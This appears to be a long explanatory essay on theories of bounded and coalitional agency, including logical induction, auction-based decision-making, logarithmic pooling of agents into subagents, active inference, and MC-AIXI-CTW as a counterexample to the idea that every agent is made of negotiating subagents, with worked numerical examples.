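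Garrabrant and several colleagues set out their alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016). It works like a stock market that opens every day:

1. A theorem prover adds newly proved statements to a growing list.
2. The reasoner announces a price between $0 and $1 for shares in various statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability.
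3. Trading programs buy and sell shares at these prices. Any program can take part if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days, such as the square or the cube.
4. The reasoner must choose prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The fourth step is the logical induction criterion, which forces the prices towards coherence. Suppose a share in a statement costs $0.50 and a share in its negation costs $0.40. A program can buy both for $0.90, and the pair is certain to be worth $1. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the program could make unlimited profits without risk. The criterion rules this out, so the two prices must eventually add up to almost exactly $1. Other simple programs exploit other kinds of incoherence, so in the limit the prices obey all the axioms of probability.

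It is not obvious that anyone could find such prices, because the reasoner has to resist every efficient program at once. Garrabrant and colleagues do it by merging the programs into one "supertrader" and finding prices at which its net trade is zero. Suppose that, at a price of m dollars, one program buys 10 × (0.7 − m) shares in a statement and another buys 5 × (0.4 − m), where a negative number means that it sells. Together they buy 9 − 15m shares, which is zero at a price of $0.60. At that price the first program buys one share and the second sells one, so they trade only with each other.

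This works because each program's trades must change continuously with the price. If a program bought a share at any price below $0.50 and sold one at $0.50 or above, it would trade at every price. The programs also have limited budgets, which add up to a finite amount. A program can gain only slightly more than the others lose, and the others can't lose more than they have, so no program makes unlimited profits. The supertrader takes more programs into account every day, so it eventually includes each one.

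*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, states the main theorem, that for any theorem prover there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion. *Logical Induction* also proves that ten further desirable properties of such a reasoner follow from this criterion alone.

The traders in this market can be as crude as we like. One might do nothing except sell shares in the claim that some large number ending in 5 is prime. It has no probability distribution or utility function, and its money is only an entry in the reasoner's accounts, but it still helps correct the prices. Another trader might be a small Bayesian. The theorem applies to both, so the whole can have coherent beliefs even if its parts have neither coherent beliefs nor goals.

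However, the theorem gives no date by which the prices become coherent. After a million days, a statement and its negation could still cost $0.90 together. The calculation is also enormous, because the reasoner must balance the trades of more and more programs across more and more statements. The construction shows that such a reasoner is possible in principle, but not that a brain or a neural network could work this way. Ngo considers logical induction a departure from Bayesianism because it doesn't require probabilities to obey the axioms at each moment.

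### Programs that bid for control

A reasoner with good probabilities still has to choose actions. Bayesian decision theory assumes logical omniscience here too, since an agent can't pick the option with the highest expected utility if the calculation would take longer than its lifetime. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer address this problem in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a long series of decisions and has a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an action and predict the reward for taking it. Roughly, the agent is rational in their sense if it tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that predict high rewards and turn out to be right.

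One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction before each decision. Every hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward.

Suppose that every day the agent can have either 20 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of pi is a 7. The digit is different each day, and the agent can't calculate it in time. Two hypotheses compete for control:

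- The optimist always recommends the ticket and promises 50 cents.
- The cautious hypothesis always recommends the 20 cents and promises exactly that.

The optimist wins the first auctions. It pays 50 cents each time and gets back 10 cents on average, so it loses about 40 cents a day. If it starts with $2, it typically runs out of money after about five days. The cautious hypothesis then takes control and breaks even every day. This works without anyone giving the agent a probability distribution over the digits of pi.

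A third hypothesis could have a fast way to calculate the digits and promise $1 for the ticket when the digit is a 7 and 20 cents for the safe option when it isn't. It would keep both promises, so the agent should learn to follow it, which would raise the average reward from 20 to 28 cents, but the agent has to try it first. In a prediction market, everyone can see whether a forecast was right, but an agent that took the 20 cents may never find out what the ticket would have paid. It therefore can't judge a hypothesis without sometimes doing what it recommends. For this reason, the agent gives even unsuccessful hypotheses small sums from time to time, so that they can win another auction. If these sums become small enough on average, the tests barely lower the average reward in the long run.

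Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet their criterion. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the long run, so the agent can do badly for any finite period. Repeated testing is also dangerous when mistakes are permanent, as when an agent tests the advice to walk off a cliff. And the theory takes the rewards as given, so it doesn't explain how the agent decides which outcomes are worth having.

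### Markets, auctions and votes

In 2025 Ngo combined these ideas into a design for coalitional agents. He wanted decision procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following the rules honestly. In one such procedure, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Neither has to say how much they like cake, so neither can gain by lying about it.

Ngo's design has a different mechanism for each of three tasks:

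| Task | Mechanism | What makes subagents behave |
|---|---|---|
| Forming beliefs | A prediction market | Bad forecasts lose money |
| Choosing actions | An auction for the right to carry out a plan | The winner pays its bid and receives only what the plan earns |
| Setting values | A vote decided by drawing one ballot at random | Without side deals, nobody gains by voting against their favourite option |

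The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, giving more weight to the more confident subagents. Ngo objects that a subagent could then gain by anticipating the others and misreporting its own view. In a market, a subagent can specialise in the questions it knows best and profit from any inconsistency it finds, as the programs do in logical induction.

Ngo doesn't want to choose actions the same way, because predicting a plan is easier than carrying it out. Someone can make money by correctly predicting any one part of a wedding, such as the date or the cake, but making the wedding happen requires coordinating the venue, the guests and the food. Ngo therefore thinks a single plan needs control over many actions at once. He takes the auction from Oesterheld and colleagues because it discourages subagents from exaggerating how good their plans are.

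For values, he follows the philosophers Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who model moral decisions as votes in a parliament where each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This resembles the random leader that Wyeth thought might take over a coalition, except that the leader changes with every vote. Ngo expects subagents to avoid much of the waste by making deals. For example, one subagent might want to spend Sunday hiking while another wants to read at home. Each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0, and both value a short walk followed by an hour with a book at 0.7. Both do better by voting for the compromise, which gives each of them 0.7, than by voting for their favourites, which gives each an expected value of 0.5.

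These deals need some way to enforce them, however. If the reader votes for the compromise, the hiker gets 0.7 by doing the same, but by secretly voting for the hike it gets

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85

The reader then expects only 0.35. The reader has the same temptation, so without trust or a binding promise both vote for their favourites. Ngo criticised the merger of Alice and Bob into one maximiser because the loser might break the agreement, and his voting system has a similar problem. Subagents that vote together every week might solve it by punishing any that cheat. He also notes that when subagents can bargain, they have a reason to start with extreme positions so that others will offer them something to be more moderate.

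A coalition that follows these procedures may have no obvious beliefs or goals of its own, even if all its subagents do. Ngo suggests treating the prices in its prediction market as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. But the coalition would still not be an expected-utility maximiser. In the example without a deal, it strictly prefers an even chance of hiking or reading to either one for certain, which no expected-utility maximiser can do.

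Ngo reaches this design by modifying active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make some predictions come true instead of revising them. More boldly, he also expects that, in many cases, maximisers who could bargain ideally over how to make joint decisions would arrive at roughly the same procedure. If so, the whole would be much the same whether we started with maximisers or with the parts of a predictive brain.

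Ngo's main evidence is Critch's result on shifting weights, which he takes as a sign that bargainers would end up with some kind of prediction market. Critch's rule shifts weights exactly as money moves among Kelly bettors, which supports this, but only for beliefs. Nobody has shown that bargainers would also choose auctions for actions or random ballots for values, and Ngo calls his proposal vague and tentative.

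The theorems also cover each mechanism separately, but the mechanisms could interfere with one another. A subagent could bet in the prediction market that the walker will get wet, then win the auction and have her leave her umbrella at home. It could also win the auction with an ambitious plan, carry it out badly and vote to count the result as a success. As with lies and broken promises, the danger is greatest among the sophisticated subagents near the top of the hierarchy. For units such as shape recognisers, an ordinary weighted average might work as well as a market.

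Values are the weakest part of the design. Subagents can settle a bet on rain by checking the weather, and they can judge a plan by whether it earns the reward it was supposed to, but they have no comparable way to check whether they voted for the right values. This is why Ngo uses a vote instead of a market. One commenter on his proposal suggested running two markets, one for an event's probability and one for its "shouldness", and dividing the second price by the first to get the event's expected utility. An event with a probability of 0.2 and a shouldness of 0.3 would have an expected utility of 1.5. The commenter admitted that bets on shouldness would be hard to settle, because the only standard for them is what the coalition eventually decides to value.

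## Rebuilding by pooling distributions, with no smallest part

The subagents in Ngo's design place bets, bid for control and vote, while the coalition they form consists of prices, auctions and ballots. For that coalition to join a larger one, the design would have to explain how prices, auctions and ballots can themselves place bets. Logical induction has the same problem, because its parts are trading programs and the whole is a list of prices. A theory in which parts and wholes are the same kind of thing avoids this problem and may not need a smallest part.

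### One kind of object at every level

In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit considers systems where it helps to treat at least two layers as agents, such as a company and its departments. He thinks nobody has good mathematics for these systems, and he lists three requirements for it. Objects at different levels must be of the same type, they must represent something like intentions, and the theory must be rich enough for real situations, including conflicts between layers.

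Kulveit's example of a theory that fails is one in which agents vote to produce a contract. A contract can't vote, so the theory can't be applied again to the result. Harsanyi's weighted sum does better because it combines maximisers into another maximiser, but it requires them all to share the same beliefs. Kulveit wants a theory in which a company can have different beliefs from its employees and goals that concern them, such as making them more loyal. He would also like it to describe a whole that gains agency at its parts' expense. He says some people have a kind of internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their motives, and he hopes for a theory that could express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

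Kulveit argues by analogy with game theory that such a theory might exist. Before John von Neumann and others worked out the mathematics, knowledge of conflict and cooperation was scattered across military strategy, gambling and board games, and few people would have expected one theory to cover it all. Kulveit suspects that companies, states and bodies similarly share a common structure. The analogy is a reason to look for the theory, but it isn't much evidence that anyone will find it.

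A reviewer of Kulveit's post sketched a toy model in which two agents may not form a single agent together. In this model, an observer may attribute beliefs and a utility function to someone only if they make what that person did the single best choice. Suppose two people can each pick heads, pick tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each may believe that the other would anticipate and exploit a definite pick, which makes tossing the single best choice. But the pair could have had any combination of heads and tails for certain. Tossing gives them each of the four combinations with a chance of 1/4, and no maximiser values that lottery above the best of the four, so tossing can't be the pair's single best choice. The observer can therefore attribute beliefs and a utility function to each person but not to the pair. If both pick heads instead, the observer can attribute them to the pair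 too.

### Agents as probability distributions

In the model that Lee and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, a group of agents always forms an agent, because it takes so little to be one. An agent is a probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes, none of which has probability zero. The idea comes from active inference, where predictions double as goals. An agent's utility for an outcome o is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome:

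u(o) = ln P(o)

An outcome with probability 0.5 has a utility of about −0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has −2.30. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because language models learn to predict text by maximising the log probability of the words that actually come next.

To form a whole, they take a weighted sum of the parts' utilities and turn it back into a distribution. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the result is a logarithmic pool:

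P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. The last layer of a language model combines scores for the next word in the same way, which is part of the method's appeal.

Suppose a woman reads on half her evenings, walks on 30 per cent of them and goes to the cinema on the rest. We can describe her as an equal-weight pool of a homely part and an outgoing part:

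| | Reading | Walking | Cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homely part | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Outgoing part | 0.296 | 0.373 | 0.331 |
| The woman | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

For reading, √(0.7 × 0.296) is about 0.455. The same calculation gives 0.273 for walking and 0.182 for the cinema. These add up to 0.91, and dividing each by 0.91 gives her probabilities.

To prove that any agent splits into any number of distinct parts, Lee and colleagues choose all the parts but one, then solve for the last so that it offsets the others' deviations from the whole. Here we chose the homely part freely, and that choice determined the outgoing part. Each part is also a distribution without zeros, so it can be split the same way. If we divide its weight among its own parts, the whole stays the same, so we can describe one level in more detail without changing the levels above. The model needs no base case, because a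 distribution counts as an agent whatever it consists of.

The same freedom makes the parts nearly impossible to identify. An observer can suppose that the woman contains a part that goes to the cinema on 98 per cent of evenings and divides the others equally between reading and walking. The observer can then calculate a second part, which goes about once in 800 evenings, so that the two still pool to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Nothing in her choices favours the homely and outgoing parts over these two.

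### Requiring every part to gain

Lee and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition, that each part should be better off in the whole than by itself. They measure the change in a part's expected utility:

change for part i = Σ P(o) × ln Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) × ln Pᵢ(o)

The first sum is what the part can expect when events follow the whole's probabilities, and the second is what it can expect when they follow its own. For the homely part, these are about −1.12 and −0.80, so it loses 0.32 by joining. The outgoing part loses about 0.03, so neither part has a reason to accept the split, even though it is valid.

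With only two outcomes, no split can satisfy the condition. If one part gives reading a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.9, with walking as the only alternative, their equal-weight pool gives reading about 0.79. Reading is the favourite outcome of both parts, so the first part gains because the pool makes reading more likely, and the second loses because the pool makes it less likely. In general, a part gains only if the pool gives its favourite outcome a higher probability than the part does. The pooled probability always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities given by the parts, so they can't all gain. If one part favours reading and the other favours walking, both lose.

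A third outcome makes mutual gain possible. Here two parts decide on dinner, with equal weights:

| | Pasta | Curry | Fish | Change in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry lover | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | +0.13 |
| Fish lover | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | +0.13 |
| The whole | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | |

Each part nearly vetoes the other's speciality, so they end up with pasta almost every time. Both gain, even though the curry lover now gets curry on one evening in ninety instead of one in ten, because utility in this model is log probability. By that measure, the "curry lover" always liked pasta best, and its occasional curries count as lapses. Someone who eats curry every tenth evening because they enjoy it might reasonably object to that interpretation.

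If the same two parts tossed a coin each evening to decide who was in charge, each would lose 0.23. Tossing a coin for control amounts to averaging the distributions directly, and Lee and colleagues prove that distinct parts can never all gain from this. Within this model, Ngo was right to tell Wyeth that choosing a leader at random is wasteful. The result counts equally against the random ballots in Ngo's own design, unless the subagents make deals first.

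Some agents are incompatible under any weights. If three parts are each 98 per cent certain of a different dinner, each gains only when the whole is more than 98 per cent certain of its favourite. The whole can't be that certain of two dinners at once.

The stricter condition also changes which agents are irreducible. A part's gain equals its entropy minus the whole's entropy, minus a penalty for how far the two distributions differ. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero for certainty up to about 1.10 for three equally likely outcomes. So a part can gain only if its distribution is more spread out than the whole's, much as Dennett's homunculi had to be stupider than the systems they served. An agent that gives every outcome the same probability has the highest possible entropy, and Lee and colleagues show that it can't be made up of parts that all gain.

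We also cannot rebuild the woman by pooling parts that are all less decided than she is. Her entropy is 1.03, and when three-outcome distributions are that close to even, their pool has at least as much entropy as the least even of them. Pooling such parts would therefore produce somebody less decided than she is.

We therefore get terminal units back, but where the division stops depends on how finely the observer describes the possible outcomes, not on whether a unit is too simple to have parts. An edge detector that reports only "edge" or "no edge" has two outcomes, so it is irreducible by this test. If we describe the same detector as reporting a vertical edge, a horizontal edge or no edge, it has three outcomes and the proof no longer applies. In larger cases, it isn't clear that the division must stop at all, since the parts' entropy could rise by smaller and smaller steps.

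### A whole that gains while its parts lose

Even when every member of a group gains, some of the parts that make up a member may lose. Suppose the woman plans her evenings with a friend who, alone, would read on 78 per cent of evenings, walk on 17 per cent and go to the cinema on 5 per cent. With equal weights, the pair reads on about 66 per cent of evenings, walks on 24 per cent and goes to the cinema on 11 per cent. The woman gains 0.12, because the pair does what she likes best more often than she would alone.

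If her homely and outgoing parts replace her, each with half of her weight, the pair behaves exactly as before, but each part loses about 0.06 compared with acting alone. Alone, the homely part would have read even more than the pair does, and the outgoing part would have gone out much more. Lee and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also prove that in any group where everyone gains, any member can be split so that one of its parts has an arbitrarily large loss.

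This counts against the hope that one account of cooperation could hold at every level. In Kulveit's terms, the friendship is kind to the woman and unkind to all of her parts, and both descriptions are correct. It also means that checking a coalition's large members can't establish that the coalition suits its smallest ones.

If an agent can be divided into parts that all gain, so can any agent whose distribution is similar enough. The proof adjusts each part's probability for an outcome in proportion to the change in the whole's probability, then rescales so that each part's probabilities sum to one. A little more training therefore needn't destroy a coalition that benefits all its members, although the theorem doesn't give a general limit on how large the change can be.

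### What the distributions leave out

Every part in this model has a utility function, given by the logarithm of its probabilities, just as Shah's recipe gave one for any policy, but this doesn't make the parts maximisers. A maximiser with the woman's utilities would read every evening, since reading has the highest log probability. She instead chooses each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, which is Ortega and Braun's rule for imperfect choosers with equal default probabilities and β set at 1.

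A woman would have the same distribution if she threw a ten-sided die each evening and read on 1 to 5, walked on 6 to 8 and went to the cinema on 9 or 10. Changing the payoffs could reveal that she was following the die, but the model describes only what she does at one moment under one set of conditions. We therefore can't use it to tell a heuristic from a planner at any level of the decomposition.

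It also makes no distinction between expecting something and wanting it. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general version that separates the two, in which every part can gain even with only two outcomes. Suppose that, from habit, one part stays in on nine evenings out of ten but would rather go out, while another goes out on nine evenings out of ten but would rather stay in. The agent formed by pooling them stays in half the time, so each part gets what it prefers five times as often as before. The impossibility for two outcomes therefore depends on assuming that a part's behaviour reveals what is good for it, an assumption that might fail for a crude heuristic in particular.

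Lee and colleagues apply the stricter version to the Waluigi effect in language models, in which training a model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to bring out. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero in Nintendo's video games.) If training gives more weight to a helpful persona while the model as a whole must stay close to what it was, other personas have to offset the change. Either other friendly personas lose weight, or a hostile persona with opposite tendencies gains it.

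That is a theorem about pools. As with their other decompositions, Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found these personas inside a real network. Countless sets of personas fit the same outputs, just as countless pairs of parts fit the woman's evenings, so a researcher has to look inside a network to find out which of them it contains.

### Agents within agents in active inference

Active inference, which Kulveit likes because it tries to express everything as beliefs, gives a fuller account of where one agent ends and another begins. It places the boundary at a Markov blanket, the set of states through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. For a cell, this would include the receptors and channels in its membrane. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside tells us nothing further about the inside. According to the free energy principle, the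 theory behind active inference, anything that maintains such a boundary behaves as if it were doing approximate Bayesian inference about its surroundings. Such a system also has built-in expectations about the states it will be in, and these serve as its preferences because it acts to make them come true.

If cells can do this, perhaps organs, bodies and groups of people can too, each building its blanket from the blankets of its members. In *An active inference model of collective intelligence* (2021), an agent at any scale can in principle consist of smaller agents and belong to a larger one. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes blankets of blankets "all the way up, and all the way down".

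Unlike a logarithmic pool, a blanket can fail to exist. According to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), a collection of agents forms a larger agent only if the connections between them are sparse enough that the members facing outwards shield the rest from the environment. If every member dealt directly with the environment, the group would have no interior. In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, cells building a body must also share a model of the finished structure, so that each can infer its place from the signals around it. A researcher can look for these features in a real system, but could not tell from any measurement of a woman's evenings which distributions she is a pool of.

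Even when parts and whole are of the same type, one can't simply infer the whole's beliefs from the parts. Heins and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, found a case where the individual and collective levels match exactly. Their agents are the units of a spin glass, a model from physics in which each unit points up or down and influences the others. Together, the units carry out a recognised form of statistical inference. But the match is "very fragile", and simple changes to the agents' models or to how they interact destroy it.

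In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of agents inside a fixed blanket and had the group play a three-armed bandit, a gambling task in which each arm pays out with some unknown probability. They then estimated from the group's choices alone what model of the task it seemed to be using, as a psychologist would with a volunteer. The researchers chose a task simple enough that the group's model and its members' models had the same form, but they still found the relation between them "non-trivial". They knew of no earlier study that had reconstructed an emergent group's model in this way.

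*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a model for a whole school of fish that yields a belief about which way its surroundings get darker. Earlier work on swarms as estimators usually gave each member a reduced version of the group's model, but this paper hypothesises that the school's collective movements perform the inference. If that is right, a group could be roughly Bayesian even if its members follow much simpler rules. The same-type requirement would then be a choice about how to describe the members, and a biologist might do better to drop it.

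The free energy principle also shares a weakness with log-probability utilities. It attributes beliefs and preferences to anything with a lasting boundary, arguably including a drop of oil in water. Finding that a unit has a Markov blanket therefore doesn't show that it would respond to a change in its payoffs.

### Selection at different scales

One objection to all theories that treat every level alike is that selection acts differently at different levels. We should expect an agent to plan about as far ahead as the time selection takes to replace it. A company can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years, but not if it might fail next spring. We should also expect agents to cooperate over roughly the range at which selection acts on them as a unit. The ants in a colony mostly survive or die out together, so they mostly cooperate. Neither the time nor the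 range appears in a distribution over outcomes, which could equally well describe an ant, a colony or a company. Yet knowing them may help us predict how each will behave more than knowing that it has parts.

Selection alone also doesn't explain how millions of people who have never met can build a country, defeat its rivals and start a space programme. A plausible explanation is that sufficiently intelligent agents generalise, so the values people acquired in small groups extend to strangers. Ants don't seem to do this. If agents generalise in this way only above some level of intelligence, a theory that applies equally to ants and people will leave out one of the most important differences between them.

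Kulveit could reply that he asked for a common language, not for agents that all behave alike. Biologists use game theory for bacteria and political scientists use it for governments, without concluding that bacteria behave like governments. The modeller has to supply the players and payoffs each time. Similarly, we could use distributions or blankets at every level and rely on facts about selection to determine what goes into them. Most of the predictions would then come from those facts, but we could still describe a conflict between a cell and a body in the same terms as one between a citizen and a state.

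The objection is harder for Ngo to answer, because he wants more than a common language. He expects subagents to compete and cooperate at every level, but bargaining serves no purpose between shape recognisers, whereas it does between political worldviews. Logarithmic pooling applies the same formula to both.

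## Judging what is left of the Bayesian picture

Calling agents Bayesian maximisers may mean that they contain a store of probabilities, a utility function and a mechanism that multiplies the two. It may mean only that they behave as if they contained these parts, or that they ought to behave that way, so that any departure is a mistake even if nobody can avoid it.

What the terminal units are bears directly only on the claim about how agents are built. If the units are heuristics, agents are not maximisers at every level, although a maximiser may still appear at a higher level, as in the device made of switches. A whole agent's behaviour depends much more on how its units fit together than on what the units are. For example, a market of Kelly bettors follows Bayes' rule whether the bettors maximise anything or just apply a formula.

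The units an agent is made of matter least to the claim about how it ought to behave. A bookkeeper's totals should be right whether she works them out in her head or on an abacus. Her equipment matters only if it can't do the sums, since it would be odd to blame her for not doing a calculation it can't do. Much of the disagreement between Wyeth and Ngo about AIXI depends on which of these claims they are debating.

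### An agent with one set of beliefs and one goal

Wyeth begins with the claim that all agents consist of subagents, and offers two counterexamples, the basic chess engine and MC-AIXI-CTW. MC-AIXI-CTW is a program that plans with a single belief distribution and takes its goals from a single reward signal. Unlike the chess engine, it has to learn the rules of its world. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents it as the first computationally feasible agent that approximates AIXI directly.

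AIXI predicts the results of its actions by averaging over programs, and plans by checking every sequence of actions and observations up to some horizon. Both tasks require far more computation than a real computer can do. In one of the test problems, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, with four possible moves and 16 possible observations at each step. Looking eight steps ahead would require comparing 64^8 (about 280 trillion) sequences, even ignoring differences in reward.

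MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures instead. Before each move, it runs hundreds or thousands of simulations, drawing every observation from its own predictions and adding up the rewards. It tries actions that did well in earlier simulations more often in later ones, but still tries the others occasionally. Once a simulation goes beyond the situations that earlier ones reached, the program picks the remaining moves at random. After the simulations, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

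To make its predictions, the program turns everything it observes into bits and uses prediction suffix trees, which look at the last few bits and give a probability for the next one. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, give an example where the next bit is a 1 with probability 0.3 whenever the last two bits were a 1 and then a 0. The program estimates such probabilities by counting. If it has seen a zeroes and b ones in the same situation, the probability of another 1 is

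(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

so four ones and no zeroes give 4.5/5 = 0.9.

The program isn't told how many bits a tree should look at, so it averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, giving more weight to simpler ones, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the maximum depth is one bit, there are only two trees, one that ignores the past and one that looks at the last bit, and each starts with half the weight. Suppose the bits alternate between 0 and 1. After eight bits, the data are 70 times as probable under the tree that looks at the last bit as under the other, so that tree has almost 99 per cent of the weight.

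At depth five there are already 458,330 trees. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several problems, the number of trees has more than 10^28 digits. Context tree weighting, the "CTW" in the program's name, gets the exact average without handling the trees one by one. It keeps one large tree and calculates for each node

P(node) = ½ × P(stop here) + ½ × P(left branch) × P(right branch)

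where "stop here" means ignoring all earlier bits. Each new bit affects only the nodes on one path through the tree, so about a hundred small updates replace the enormous sum.

Veness and colleagues tested the program on eight small problems without giving it the rules. With enough practice and search, it came close to the best possible performance on all of them, and it matched or beat the two rival programs they tried. One problem was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays at random, except that he always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors, which loses to rock a third of the time, and to follow each loss with paper, which is then certain to win. This earns an average of a quarter of a point per round, which is what the program scored.

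In another problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The player can hear which one only while sitting down, and has to stand up before opening the other door. The program averaged 3.97 points per step. A version with the same predictions but a simpler planner, which compared only the first moves of its simulations, lost 0.97 points per step. The program also played a version of Pac-Man in which it had to learn the maze and could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

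This is enough to refute the claim that every useful agent consists of negotiating subagents, but it is much weaker evidence about agents in an open-ended world. The program needed five million rounds to master a poker game with three cards, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the program to handle real images or sound. It also relies on heuristics where maximising would take too much computation. Working out exactly when an experiment is worthwhile is intractable, so during training the program tries random actions on a fixed schedule.

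### Whether the averaged models count as parts

A defender of coalitional agency could object that MC-AIXI-CTW does contain a coalition of trees. The trees predict the next bit differently, and each gains or loses influence according to how well it has predicted. Their weights change in the same way as the wealth of Kelly bettors, so a market of bettors with the same forecasts would make the same predictions.

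The error test gives some reason to call a tree a subagent. When the bits alternate, the tree that ignores the past keeps giving each value a probability of about one half. But the trees fail the bargaining test because they have no goals. They predict rewards along with everything else the program observes, but none of them prefers a large reward to a small one or favours a plan. If an engineer changed the planner to seek low rewards instead of high ones, the program would behave very differently, but each tree would still make the same forecast from the same history.

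The program also stores only counts and probabilities for the nodes of one large tree, so the smaller trees don't exist in it as separate objects. Someone who lists them is expanding a formula, much like the observer who divides a woman's evenings between a homely part and an outgoing part. The nodes do exist in the program, but each is a counter with a fixed rule, which makes it a poor candidate for an agent.

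Veness and colleagues prove that a weighted average of environment models is itself an environment model, which one can average with others. Beliefs can therefore have the same form at every level, as Kulveit wanted for agents, without requiring agents at the lower levels. This supports Wyeth's view that an agent may need several incompatible models but needn't make them compete. He expects that good algorithms exist for keeping such models, and context tree weighting is one for a narrow class of them.

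The class is narrow because all the trees predict the same bits, so the program can compare their records directly. The parts Ngo has in mind may not describe the world in the same terms.

### AIXI as a standard of performance

Wyeth treats AIXI as a standard that real agents may approximate in different ways, without claiming that they are built like it. Veness and colleagues similarly call it an "optimality notion", which defines the best behaviour when computation is unlimited. *From AGI to ASI* describes the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence based on this standard. The score is an agent's weighted average reward, which is what AIXI maximises, so by definition no agent can score higher than AIXI, though nobody can compute the score exactly. An agent made of heuristics and an agent made of maximisers could have the same score, so finding that an agent is ultimately made of heuristics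 wouldn't count against the standard.

Wyeth argues from selection that real agents should come close to the Bayesian picture. He says evolution and training favour intelligence because it is useful, and to be useful an agent has to learn enough about the world to get what matters locally, such as offspring. Subagents that don't help the agent form beliefs and pursue goals shouldn't survive this process. Wyeth accepts subagents that do help, especially if limited heuristics and models count. He also admits that Ngo's account partly fits AlphaGo Zero and its successors, in which the network that suggests moves blurs the line between beliefs and goals.

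The argument gives more reason to expect competent behaviour in the circumstances where selection took place than to expect one utility function that holds in all circumstances. Slime moulds have been under selection for a very long time, and their choices between two food patches still depend on whether a third is present. Selection could also favour a coalition if that were the most efficient way to get good beliefs.

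AIXI has another weakness as a standard, unrelated to subagents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of prior, and cites Jan Leike and Hutter's example of the dogmatic prior. Suppose the prior makes AIXI almost certain that it will never receive another reward if it departs from some policy, such as sitting still. As long as sitting still earns a little reward, AIXI keeps doing it and never discovers that this belief is false. It is still maximising expected reward under its own prior. Making the agent explore can solve this problem, for instance by having it pick a hypothesis at random according to its probability and act on it for a while. But "do what AIXI would do" is not a definite standard until someone has chosen the prior.

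The goals, at least, can be more varied than a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets AIXI maximise a utility function over entire histories and shows that a best policy exists if the function is continuous. Roughly, this means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without such a condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, which is worth 1 − 1/n on day n, and never pressing it is worth nothing. Waiting one more day is always better than pressing now, but waiting forever is worth nothing. The standard accommodates a wide range of goals within this limit, but it takes the utility function as given, whereas Ngo wants to know how an agent with conflicting subagents arrives at its goals.

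### Concepts that the agent doesn't have yet

Ngo concedes little when he says that the unit that picks up a cup may be a maximiser with bounded scope. As he points out, people who call an agent a utility-maximiser usually mean one whose aims have no limit in time or scope. A thousand units that each maximise something for a second don't by themselves form an agent that compares possible careers. So even if the smallest units are maximisers, that doesn't support the classical view of whole agents.

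At higher levels, Ngo thinks, agents have to form new concepts and combine subagents with different ontologies (sets of concepts for describing the world). He contrasts such agents with Stockfish, a leading chess engine, which plays moves that violate every standard intuition because it has calculated so many continuations. A planner that precise has little need for a critic that distrusts plans it can't follow, though Ngo notes that even Stockfish remains vulnerable to engines based on neural networks. A less precise planner still benefits from such a critic.

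A Bayesian can sometimes treat the critic's distrust as evidence. Suppose the planner gives its plan a 95 per cent chance of success, and the critic has objected to 90 per cent of the plans that failed and 30 per cent of those that succeeded. After an objection, the chance of success is

0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.86

The two subagents needn't share any concepts for this to work, but the critic needs a track record with similar plans. If the plan is the first of its kind, nobody knows which earlier plans to count as similar, and Ngo's problem returns.

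Ngo expects AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents to converge in the limit of optimal planning. He thinks AIXI becomes relevant again once agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he places "well past" superintelligence. Below that level, he considers coalitional agency a much better framework, even for agents far more capable than humans.

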